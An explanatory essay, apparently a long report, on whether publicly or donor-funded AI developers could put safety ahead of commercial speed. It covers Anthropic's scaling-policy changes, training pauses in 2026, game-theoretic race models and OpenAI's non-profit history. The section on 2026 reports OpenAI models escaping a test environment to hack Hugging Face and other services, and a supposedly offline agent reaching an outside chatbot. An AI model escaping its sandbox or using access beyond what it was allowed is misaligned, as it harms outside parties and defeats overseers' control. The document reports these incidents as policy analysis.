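# The argument that AI developers without revenue pressure could put safety first

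## What the argument claims and what it assumes

A few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build most frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. They fund the work by selling access to the models and by raising money from investors who expect a return. Some people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI, such as its use in cyberattacks or a loss of human control over it, think this way of funding the work is part of the danger. In its simplest form, their argument is that a developer with no need to earn money could accept delays for the sake of safety that a company would not.

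Revenue pressure is the push to release a model sooner, or to spend less on safety, in order to win customers, investors or market share. A public-interest developer is an organisation that builds AI models with government or donor money and does not need to earn revenue or returns for investors.

The view that commerce adds to the danger of AI is not a fringe opinion, and even Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, shares it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that the pursuit of business can push companies into a "race to the bottom" that worsens the dangers of AI. Karpf (2026) attacks Amodei's essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* and agrees with little else in it, but accepts this warning and calls a race for market share and investor cash a recipe for the worst outcomes.

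Public-interest developers differ in who funds and controls them. Some are state-run, with one or more governments employing the researchers and owning or renting the computers. Many proposals for a "CERN for AI", a jointly funded laboratory named after the European particle-physics centre, take this form. Others are donor-funded, as OpenAI was when it began as a non-profit. Others are private companies that build models with government grants, capital or computing time. Such a company fits the definition only while public money covers its costs. If it also has private shareholders, or expects to rely on sales once the grant ends, it faces revenue pressure early.

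### The argument in four steps

Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Revenue pressure makes AI developers trade caution for speed.
2. A developer without revenue pressure can wait.
3. Such a developer will choose to wait when safety calls for it.
4. Its waiting makes the world safer.

The claim that public-interest developers *could* put safety first depends only on the first two lines. The further conclusion that governments or donors should pay for such developers depends on all four, and any one of them can be false even if the others are true.

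Companies may hurry mainly for reasons other than money. Researchers want to be first to a discovery, and executives fear what a less careful rival or a hostile government would do with the lead. Those motives would remain even if a company had no customers. Where customers and investors reward caution, a developer without them has one less reason to be careful.

Whether a developer can wait depends on its funding. A laboratory with no sales still has to pay for staff and electricity during a delay, so someone must keep funding it. A laboratory with a three-year grant that requires a finished model in the third year is not much freer to wait than a start-up with three years of cash.

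The argument treats a lack of revenue pressure as a reason to be careful, when it is only the absence of one reason to hurry. With secure funding, the people in charge may still prefer to go ahead, because a launch would make their reputation or because a minister has promised one. Something else has to make them careful, such as a charter, a founder's convictions, a regulator, or a board with the power to say no.

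Delaying a release may also achieve nothing. If rivals carry on, one of them will release a model with the same dangers at about the same time. If the cautious developer is far behind the frontier, the model it delays is no more dangerous than those already on sale. Any time gained helps only if people use it to make models safer.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues make a more guarded claim about a public project in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which examines how governments could steer AI through its computing hardware. One option they discuss is a "CERN for AI", which they write "would have a different set of incentives than private sector projects". This is a weaker claim than saying the project would be safer. They go on to describe an effect on the market, where a public project could prompt companies to compete on a range of dimensions.

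Sastry and colleagues say that the project could halt for a time if a member country raised serious concerns about the safety or security of its next phase. But that halt would come from the members' say over the project, and a strong enough regulator could halt a company in much the same way. They also think that securing frontier work in one institution might be more efficient than securing it in many, though they do not claim this definitely holds, since laboratories that try different safety methods in parallel might learn faster. They are sceptical of a lone developer's restraint because others need not match a unilateral pause.

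### Did revenue pressure beat caution in 2026?

The record of 2026 bears mostly on the opening step, and mostly through two companies.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Once a model passed a set level of capability, for instance in helping someone to make a biological weapon, the company had to put stricter safeguards in place. If it could not do so in time, it would pause development and deployment. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic (2026) now keeps one list of measures that it will take whatever others do and another that it recommends to the whole industry. It also promised regular public reports on risk and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as nonbinding. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the research blog of the Centre for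 the Governance of AI, that the company lowered none of its existing safeguards but weakened its promise about future ones. For example, protection of a model's weights (its trained parameters) against theft by state-level attackers moved to the list for the industry.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, citing TIME, reports one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund identify the main reason as a collective action problem: if Anthropic slows down and others do not, less responsible developers take the lead and Anthropic loses its ability to do safety research. A donor-funded laboratory that wanted to stay at the frontier could give the same reason. Still, the decision looks commercial, and because a place at the frontier also brings customers, an outsider cannot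 easily tell the fear of losing influence from the fear of losing sales.

Anthropic gave further reasons that would apply to any developer. Its tests often could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold, and governments had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company alone. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, an American research institute, judged that the highest level of security for model weights was not yet achievable and expected that reaching it would require help from national-security agencies. A state-run developer might well get that help sooner, which would be a real advantage unrelated to revenue.

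A detail of the old policy supports the argument better than the headline does. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger expensive measures or even a pause, so, by the company's own account, the policy gave it an incentive not to make the declaration. This incentive is stronger the more a delay costs a developer, so it should be weaker for one that loses no sales by waiting.

How much caution the pledge ever secured is disputed. Williams and Freund note that a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones, and they had already thought a pause unlikely. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that the company could always revise the policy, though he grants that readers easily took it for a binding promise. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that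 it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Williams and Freund still count the rewrite as a loss, because breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny that publishing a risk report will not.

Then, within months, commercial developers began to pause. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI responded by stopping some of its training for two weeks, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that its largest planned runs were still on hold when it announced the pause in August. OpenAI said its tighter security came at "great cost and delays to frontier research". In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, still speaks of "an incredible feeling of urgency"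 to advance, which he ties partly to what others are building.

OpenAI stopped training a second time in September, after an agent in a training run that was supposed to be offline reached an outside chatbot. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Training resumed under a new restriction, as the company had judged that "the responsible approach is to conduct frontier model training with no internet access" (Business Standard, *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*). In late September, OpenAI also shelved a finished update to its flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

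OpenAI released a successor to the shelved model in less than two months. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) dates the release of GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The timing doesn't prove motive, but it shows how little time a commercial schedule leaves for delay. OpenAI's reason for holding back the earlier version was that it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", which matters as much to a business that hands its accounts to an AI agent as it does to any safety researcher.

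In its October filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it had put off training a new base model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the company also warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. This is the most direct statement of revenue pressure that any of these companies made in 2026, and a company has legal reasons not to misstate such things. It is weaker evidence of how strong the pressure is, because about 94 pages of the filing cover risks of every sort.

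Anthropic's listing on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Eleven days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced a delay of at least six weeks, until January, or longer if the work on security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers and users intend) fell short. Smaller research runs continued. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

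That rise is hard to explain if investors punish delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post on techtrenches.dev, partly attributes it to a major share index adding the company that day, which obliges index funds to buy. Its main complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because the company is the only source for both the old and new dates. It also points out that new Claude models went on sale on schedule throughout the autumn.

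Amodei claims that Anthropic has made larger sacrifices than this one. He has said that it held back a model called Mythos from February to June and probably lost much of its lead as a result, and he writes that the company has "given up revenue" for its mission at many points. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does this but says that at other times it does not.

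So revenue pressure does not make waiting impossible. Companies that were competing hard for customers and capital stopped work for weeks and, in one case, if Amodei is right, held back a model for months. Yet in most of these episodes the danger threatened the company as well as the public, since stolen weights or an agent that breaks into other firms' computers would be a commercial disaster. The pauses of 2026 provide little evidence about whether companies would pass the harder test of waiting when a risk falls almost wholly on outsiders.

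Anthropic's new waiting rule gives a rough idea of how much competition reduces caution. Nolan reports that Amodei wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before anyone uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try 14 days on its own. Some of the gap may be ordinary prudence about an experiment, but Anthropic's willingness to wait longer if its rivals must wait too is what the argument predicts.

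Anthropic faces geopolitical as well as commercial pressure to compete. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Amodei's case against a complete stop, which includes the claim that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A government laboratory would face that geopolitical pressure at least as strongly as a company does.

People can blame commercial pressure without concluding that public-interest developers are the solution. Karpf objects to the industry policing itself and wants regulation to change what the market rewards. Amodei, who is on the other side of that dispute, also wants legal rules for every frontier developer. Binding rules would slow companies and public laboratories alike. The case for public-interest developers is strongest where such rules are missing, but that is also where a cautious developer is most likely to be the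 only one that waits.

### Three objections

Critics of the argument say that public money brings its own pressures. Even without seeking profit, a public body may hurry or hide problems because of bureaucratic incentives such as budgets, deadlines, prestige and political favour. For example, an agency that has promised its government a launch by a certain date may go ahead to protect next year's budget. The objection is that a developer that can wait may not choose to.

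One objection is that governments and donors seldom provide enough money to build frontier models. An underfunded developer may lag so far behind that its caution protects nobody, or it may turn to investors and take on the revenue pressure it was meant to avoid.

Diffusion of responsibility occurs when so many bodies share a decision that none acts on a warning or answers for a failure. This worry applies most to laboratories that several governments own together, where each government can assume that another is watching.

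## A model of one cautious developer in a race

Whether a cautious developer makes the world safer by waiting depends on what its rivals do in the meantime. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, is one way to work this out. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of AI developers who can get ahead by skimping on safety, and later researchers have kept returning to it.

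In the model, teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At e = 0, a team does not mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. The model has no customers or investors, so revenue pressure has to be represented by e. The more a company stands to lose when a competitor wins, the higher its enmity.

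### How safe can the leader be?

Two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. Full safety lowers a team's score by one unit, so a lead of Δ = 0.2 lets the leader adopt a fifth of full safety without falling behind.

If the leader chooses s, the trailing team can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. It would then win, with a payoff of almost s − Δ. If it holds back, the leader wins and the trailing team's payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking is not worth the risk as long as

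s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader's safety level therefore cannot exceed Δ/e without giving its rival a reason to overtake. If Δ/e is 1 or more, the leader can be fully safe without giving its rival that reason. Armstrong and colleagues take this limit as the leader's chosen safety level.

With a lead of 0.2 and a rival whose enmity is 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If the rival minds losing less and its enmity is only 0.25, the leader's safety can reach 0.8 with the same skill, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

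In the model, disaster also becomes more likely when teams learn how capable they are. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give no risk if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows every team's capability. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that revealing capabilities can also have the opposite effect, because rivals may discover that they are far apart and have less reason to take risks.

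### Adding a public-interest developer

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, e, and mention different levels only as a possible refinement. The cases below, which are not in their paper, apply its rules to a race between a public-interest developer with e = 0 and a company with e = 1. Setting e = 0 is a generous assumption about the public-interest developer, since a government laboratory may care a great deal about being first.

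Suppose the public-interest developer leads by 0.2 and both teams choose their safety levels at the same time. The leader's safety still ends at 0.2, because the formula uses the trailing team's enmity. The trailing company thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, so it has no reason to stop cutting safety before it reaches zero. The leader can win with a safety level 0.2 above the company's, and it prefers that to letting the less careful company win, so it cuts its own safety as the company does. Anthropic similarly justified dropping its pledge to pause by the danger of less responsible developers taking the lead.

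The result changes if the leader can commit openly to s = 1 before the company chooses. The company then wins with a safety level just under 0.8, since nothing forces it to go lower. The public-interest developer loses the race, but the chance of disaster falls from 80% to just over 20%. A commercial leader with e = 1 would not make this promise, because a safe win by the company is worth nothing to it. A leader gains from the promise only if its enmity is below 0.75. The model's best support for public-interest developers is that they would be willing to make a promise that companies would not.

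But once the company has settled on 0.79, the leader could break its promise and win the race by trimming its safety from 1 to 0.98, and the resulting AI would be far safer. A company that expected this would choose a lower level in the first place, and the two teams would be back in the race that ends at 0.2. So the leader has to keep its promise even when a small breach looks harmless or beneficial.

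A promise of full safety can also make the outcome less safe. Against a company with e = 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.7 would reach a safety level of 0.7 in an ordinary race, but if it promised full safety, the other company would win with a safety level just under 0.3. The promise helps against such a company only when the lead is smaller than 0.5. Against a milder rival with e = 0.25, if the leader is 0.2 ahead, the winner's safety is about 0.8 with or without the promise.

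If the public-interest developer trails instead, it puts no pressure on the leader, because it could overtake only by being less safe and doesn't want to win that way. The leading company can then choose full safety, even with an enmity of 1.

That result holds because the race has no other company in it. If a public-interest developer joins a race in which one company already leads another by 0.2, the leader still has the same commercial rival behind it, so its safety stays at 0.2. A trailing public-interest developer helps only if it replaces a commercial rival, for instance by taking over the rival's laboratory. If the next company is then 0.3 behind, the leader's safety can rise to 0.3.

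A lead large enough to bring Δ/e to 1 would also raise the limit, which is the idea behind plans to merge laboratories into one. Lowering the enmity between companies would raise it too. Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing this by building trust, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends their model with a commitment by developers to donate extreme profits, which would leave less to compete for. Developers could take either of these measures and remain companies.

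### What the simple race leaves out

With more than two teams and known capabilities, the chance of disaster still depends on the capability gap between the top two, but a close rival becomes more likely. For e = 1 and µ = 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five. A new public-interest developer adds to that danger if it behaves like the others.

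The race model subtracts s from c, so every precaution in it slows the developer. But some safety work also makes an AI system more useful, such as teaching an agent to stay within its instructions, so the model overstates the sacrifice there. It fits better where precautions protect only outsiders.

The model also assumes that teams know exactly how safe they are. Suppose a public-interest developer trails by 0.2 behind a company whose safety is 0.5. It can win only with a safety level just under 0.3, so it should stay behind. But if it wrongly believes that its AI would be safe with probability 0.6, it will overtake, and the real chance of a safe outcome will drop from 0.5 to just under 0.3. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar problem, the "Saviour's Trap", in which a developer that considers itself safer than its rivals races ahead and raises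 the total risk. An organisation founded to be more careful than its rivals seems especially prone to overestimating its own safety.

States may also race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two superpowers that each choose between pausing (s = 1) and racing (s = 0.85, a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins). It adds a variable, C, for the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win. It also makes the winner depend partly on chance, so a small lead improves a state's odds but doesn't guarantee a win.

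One of their four outcomes, "Subversion", closely resembles a race with a cautious leader. The state in front pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. In a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty and a lead of 0.2, their formulas imply that the leader pauses whatever its rival does once C exceeds about 1.4, and that the trailing state keeps racing against a paused leader until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader still wins about 62% of the time, and the risk of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both race. A pause by the leader alone helps here partly because the leader can pause and still win.

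The higher cost of catastrophe, C, changes the older model less than it appears to. Rescaling the payoffs turns C into a lower enmity, e = W/(1 + C), where W is the winner's advantage on a scale from 0 to 1. A state that is terrified of catastrophe therefore values the outcomes in the same way as a state that does not much mind losing, and either is an equally good rival for a cautious developer.

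### Do rivals slow down too?

More recent models are more favorable to a public-interest developer, but they differ on how much it can achieve alone. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. In their model, "cautious public entry" can improve welfare in some environments. According to their university, UChicago Harris (2026), a firm that convincingly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too, and a government project that puts safety first could have the same effect.

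This is the closest formal work comes to supporting the case for a public-interest developer. The result assumes a project designed to prioritise safety, so it supports the claim that caution would help but leaves open whether a government would choose caution. In the same model, adding developers is risky because it shifts the industry's resources towards speed. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a disaster would hurt them whether or not they took part.

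Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how rivals would respond if one developer slowed down. In the model, three laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and each uses half its computing power for research that makes its AI models more capable. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan takes this figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not offer it as an estimate. If one laboratory nearly stops this research, the other two reduce their share of computing power only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If a common rule held all three to the same low level as that laboratory, the chance would fall to 6%. One laboratory acting alone therefore achieves 27% of the reduction that the rule would.

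In Gan's model, when one laboratory holds back slightly, its rivals slow down only if the prize is large compared with what each laboratory would have anyway, and they speed up if the prize is small. His main example falls exactly on the boundary between these two cases.

Commercial pressure accounts for much of the risk in Gan's model. If arriving early no longer improved a laboratory's chance of the prize, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%, even though each laboratory still ignored most of the danger it imposed on the others. Removing this contest reduces the risk by less if the laboratories already account for the full danger of their own research. Averaged over both orders of making these two changes, the contest accounts for about 65% of the gap between racing and the common rule, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. Gan set the strength of the contest so that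 laboratories would choose to spend half their computing power on research, so these figures illustrate how commercial pressure could work but don't measure its strength.

In some models, companies slow down even without a public-interest developer. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time. The danger rises as the more capable firm moves further ahead of what safety research can handle, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is moderate, they may settle into either racing or a shared slower pace, and when it is high, only the slower pace lasts. A firm can pause alone and benefit from its rival's wish to avoid disaster. In the slower pattern, a firm that is behind still races until it catches up, so a leader that pauses may lose its lead.

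Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about secrecy. If firms can hide new capabilities until release, a firm that cheats on a shared slowdown can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes the slowdown harder to sustain. In a single race that ends when someone wins, knowing that a rival is close encourages the leader to take risks, but when firms can keep reacting to each other, it lets them notice and respond to cheating. A public-interest developer that publishes its progress could therefore help or hurt safety, depending on which kind of race it is in.

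Waiting can also be a commercial strategy. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that the advantage of being first can push firms to deploy too early, but firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. A public-interest developer that always waits may be relying on others to take the risks.

All these models assume that developers calculate well, and there is little direct evidence of how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. People chose the unsafe option more often when they were falling behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. This fits the idea that a visible lead makes caution easier and that one player's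 restraint can encourage the other's. But the patterns come from exploratory analyses of a simplified game, and the players didn't have to fund a laboratory or satisfy a government.

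## OpenAI's years as a non-profit

OpenAI is the longest trial so far of a frontier developer that its founders meant to keep free of pressure to make money. They announced it on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders already argued then for a public-interest developer, on the grounds that researchers without financial obligations could concentrate better on doing good (OpenAI, 2015).

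In November 2015, Sam Altman, who would chair OpenAI jointly with Elon Musk, wrote that its bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that could endanger humanity. OpenAI (2024) published his email during a later lawsuit with Musk. In the version of the public statement in Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*, OpenAI promises to distribute AI as broadly "as is possible safely". The copy on OpenAI's own website lacks the word "safely".

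But the founders were also in a hurry. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, by critics of OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes an early email in which Altman proposed a non-profit "Manhattan Project for AI". If AI was coming anyway, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Two months after the launch, Musk asked for "a high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months, so that talented researchers would take OpenAI seriously. OpenAI had no customers or investors then, but rivalry with Google and the wish to recruit good people were enough to make its leaders hurry.

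### The pledge and the money

OpenAI announced at its founding that donors had committed $1 billion, though it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, had planned to raise $100 million. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk pressed for the bigger figure "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever others did not give.

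Musk did not cover the shortfall in the $1 billion pledged to OpenAI. OpenAI says it received less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. This is consistent with its tax filings, in which TechStory found $133.2 million in donations through 2021, about 13% of the pledge. The donors gave more than Altman and Brockman had first hoped to raise, but far less than the public had been told.

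The founders' estimate of how much money OpenAI needed rose in 2017, while they were training an AI system to play the video game Dota 2. Researchers had learned to combine hundreds of GPUs, the processors that train AI models, in a single experiment. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, told Musk that June that the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger than before. A plan he sent in July would have taken OpenAI from 600 GPUs to 5,000 for at most $18 million in the first year. Donors could have paid for that, but the plan had hardware spending rising exponentially every year. Sutskever thought less than $10 billion of hardware could be enough to build AGI, and OpenAI concluded that it would need billions of dollars a year.

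### The promise to stop competing

In 2018, OpenAI published a Charter stating the principles it would follow in developing AGI, which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI worried that the last stage of development could become a race with too little time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would vary by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

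In the race model, a developer that keeps this promise behaves like a trailing team with no enmity, so the promise helps most when no other company is close behind the leader.

OpenAI has never announced that it was invoking its Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival close to AGI and help it instead. The wording makes this easy to avoid, because OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is careful enough, shares its values and is ahead. A developer that believes it is in the lead never has to act, however close AGI is. The open letter from OpenAI's critics quotes Altman's forecast that AGI will probably arrive during the current US president's term, which ends in January 2029. On that forecast, the promise's two-year window opens by January 2027 at the latest.

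The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement, contains no promise to stop competing. Altman expects only that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds.

The Charter also committed OpenAI to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and advocacy for safety would not be enough. This commitment had more effect on what happened next, since it ruled out the cheapest way to remain a non-profit, which was to let others build the largest models.

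### From donors to investors

In July 2017, Musk told Brockman that the non-profit form had been right early on but might no longer be, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. They then spent weeks negotiating the terms of a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be chief executive, with a majority of the shares and initial control of the board.

Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting the deal, then refused in September because its terms could have left Musk with sole control of AGI. In their letter to Musk and Altman, they admitted that the idea of a financial return two or three years away had been driving their decisions, and that this was why they had not pressed the question of control. No investor had yet put in any money, so the prospect of owning shares had been enough on its own to weaken their caution.

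Musk stopped funding OpenAI the same day, saying that he would not provide "free funding for you to create a startup". Reid Hoffman, another donor, covered salaries and running costs. Musk left the board in February 2018. Altman later testified that OpenAI ran "on a shoestring" after Musk suspended his quarterly donations. OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million, according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*. But in December 2018, Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two more years "even with aggressive growth". OpenAI therefore changed its structure three months later more to get a much larger budget than to avoid running out of money.

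In March 2019, OpenAI moved most of its staff into a new company, OpenAI LP, controlled by the non-profit's board. OpenAI (2019) explained that it would have to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, supercomputers and staff, and that no existing legal form suited it. It called the new company a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, which was 100 times the investment for the first round of investors, and the non-profit would own everything above that.

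Several rules protected the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements stating that the company's duty to the Charter came before their returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where the mission and investors' interests might conflict. According to a 2022 draft message to Musk, which OpenAI later published, the board could also cancel all equity if safety required it.

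These rules limited investors' returns but did little to reduce their interest in sales. Someone who invested $10 million could earn up to $1 billion, so until OpenAI succeeded on an extraordinary scale, its investors had the same reasons to want revenue as those of any start-up. At the time, OpenAI planned to develop technology rather than products, and hoped to work out how to make money only after it had created safe AGI. It began selling access to its language models the next year.

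Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, about seven times what donors gave OpenAI in total through 2021. Altman said that autumn that OpenAI would probably need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised". For comparison, Fortune (2019) noted that United Way, a very large charity, said it raised $4.6 billion a year. Microsoft also supplied computing power, for a time as the exclusive cloud provider, and gained access to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI no longer depended on one big donor, but it now depended on Microsoft.

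Meanwhile, the charity shrank, though on paper it still controlled the company. Fortune (2026) reports that the charity's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, and that it received $4,433 in contributions in 2024.

### The board against the chief executive

In November 2023, the non-profit board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman as chief executive. He returned within a week, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026), a commentary on an investigation by The New Yorker, describes his return as a purge of the board.

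The directors had been reading memos about Altman's conduct. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that Sutskever and Dario Amodei were among the staff who compiled the memos, and that The New Yorker's reporters describe them as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". An online summary of the same investigation, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, says Sutskever accused Altman of misleading the board about internal safety protocols. These are allegations, and they concern Altman's honesty more than the danger of any particular model. The dispute was over whether the board could trust the person it relied on for information about safety.

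The board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman but could not make the decision last. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's rich partner, which had offered to hire them, and the board would have controlled very little without researchers. Employees might have backed a popular leader at a pure charity too, but OpenAI's employees also had a job offer from that partner and equity that the crisis put at risk. Investors were able to help reverse the dismissal even though the capped-profit rules gave them no vote on the chief executive.

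### The recapitalisation of 2025

OpenAI next explored ending the non-profit's control, but gave up that plan in May 2025. In a letter that month to California's Attorney General, who oversees charities there, OpenAI (2025) described its changes as an evolution "in furtherance of its mission". It said the founders had chosen a charity because they then thought it was the most effective way to pursue that mission. Investors were also pressing for change, and those in the two latest funding rounds could reportedly reclaim tens of billions of dollars if OpenAI did not loosen the non-profit's control by certain dates.

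OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, after negotiations with the Attorneys General of California and Delaware. The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission alongside profit. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, which still controls the company. It received a stake of about 26%, which Taylor (2025) valued at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone*, and will receive more shares if the company reaches a set valuation. Microsoft received 27%, worth around $135 billion. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032 but lost its exclusive cloud rights.

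The caps on profit disappeared, and shareholders now benefit in proportion to their holdings. In a simplified example, investors put in $10 billion, all with the 100-fold cap of the first round. Under the old rules, they would have taken the first $1 trillion of profit and the non-profit would have owned the rest. The Foundation's 26% stake gives it more than the old rules would have until total profits reach about $1.35 trillion, and less beyond that. Lower caps for later investors, which OpenAI had expected to set, would reduce that threshold.

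The new arrangement also changed the Foundation's incentive to be cautious. OpenAI says ordinary shares align its long-term incentives "around impact and growth". Under the caps, the charity earned nothing from moderate commercial success, but it now gains from every rise in the company's value. If the Foundation uses its power to insist on a delay, and the delay lowers that value, the Foundation loses money too.

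OpenAI argues that the mission needs capital and that the charity benefits from it. It also promised that the new company's charter would require the mission to guide the company's safety decisions. A charity with $130 billion in shares can pay for more safety research than one that spends $3.3 million a year.

Critics doubt that the Foundation is independent enough to use its control. Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition formed to oppose the restructuring, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether it is a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Not For Private Gain accepts that the deal kept several protections, including the promise to stop and assist, a majority of independent directors and some oversight by the Attorneys General, who imposed 20 requirements. But it considers the non-profit's governance of any future AGI lost.

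### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI had broken its promise to remain a non-profit. He demanded up to $134 billion and the removal of Altman and Brockman. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations were unconditional and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports.

The jury in Oakland, California, heard three weeks of testimony and rejected Musk's claims on 18 May 2026 after two hours of deliberation. It found only that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it. The court never decided whether the founders had misused his donations or broken promises to him (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*).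 Musk said he would appeal.

The case therefore left open whether the restructuring was proper, but it does show how little a donor can rely on a founding statement. Musk was the largest known donor and could afford any lawsuit, yet he got no ruling on the substance. The Attorneys General set the conditions on the 2025 deal.

### Did non-profit control change any safety decisions?

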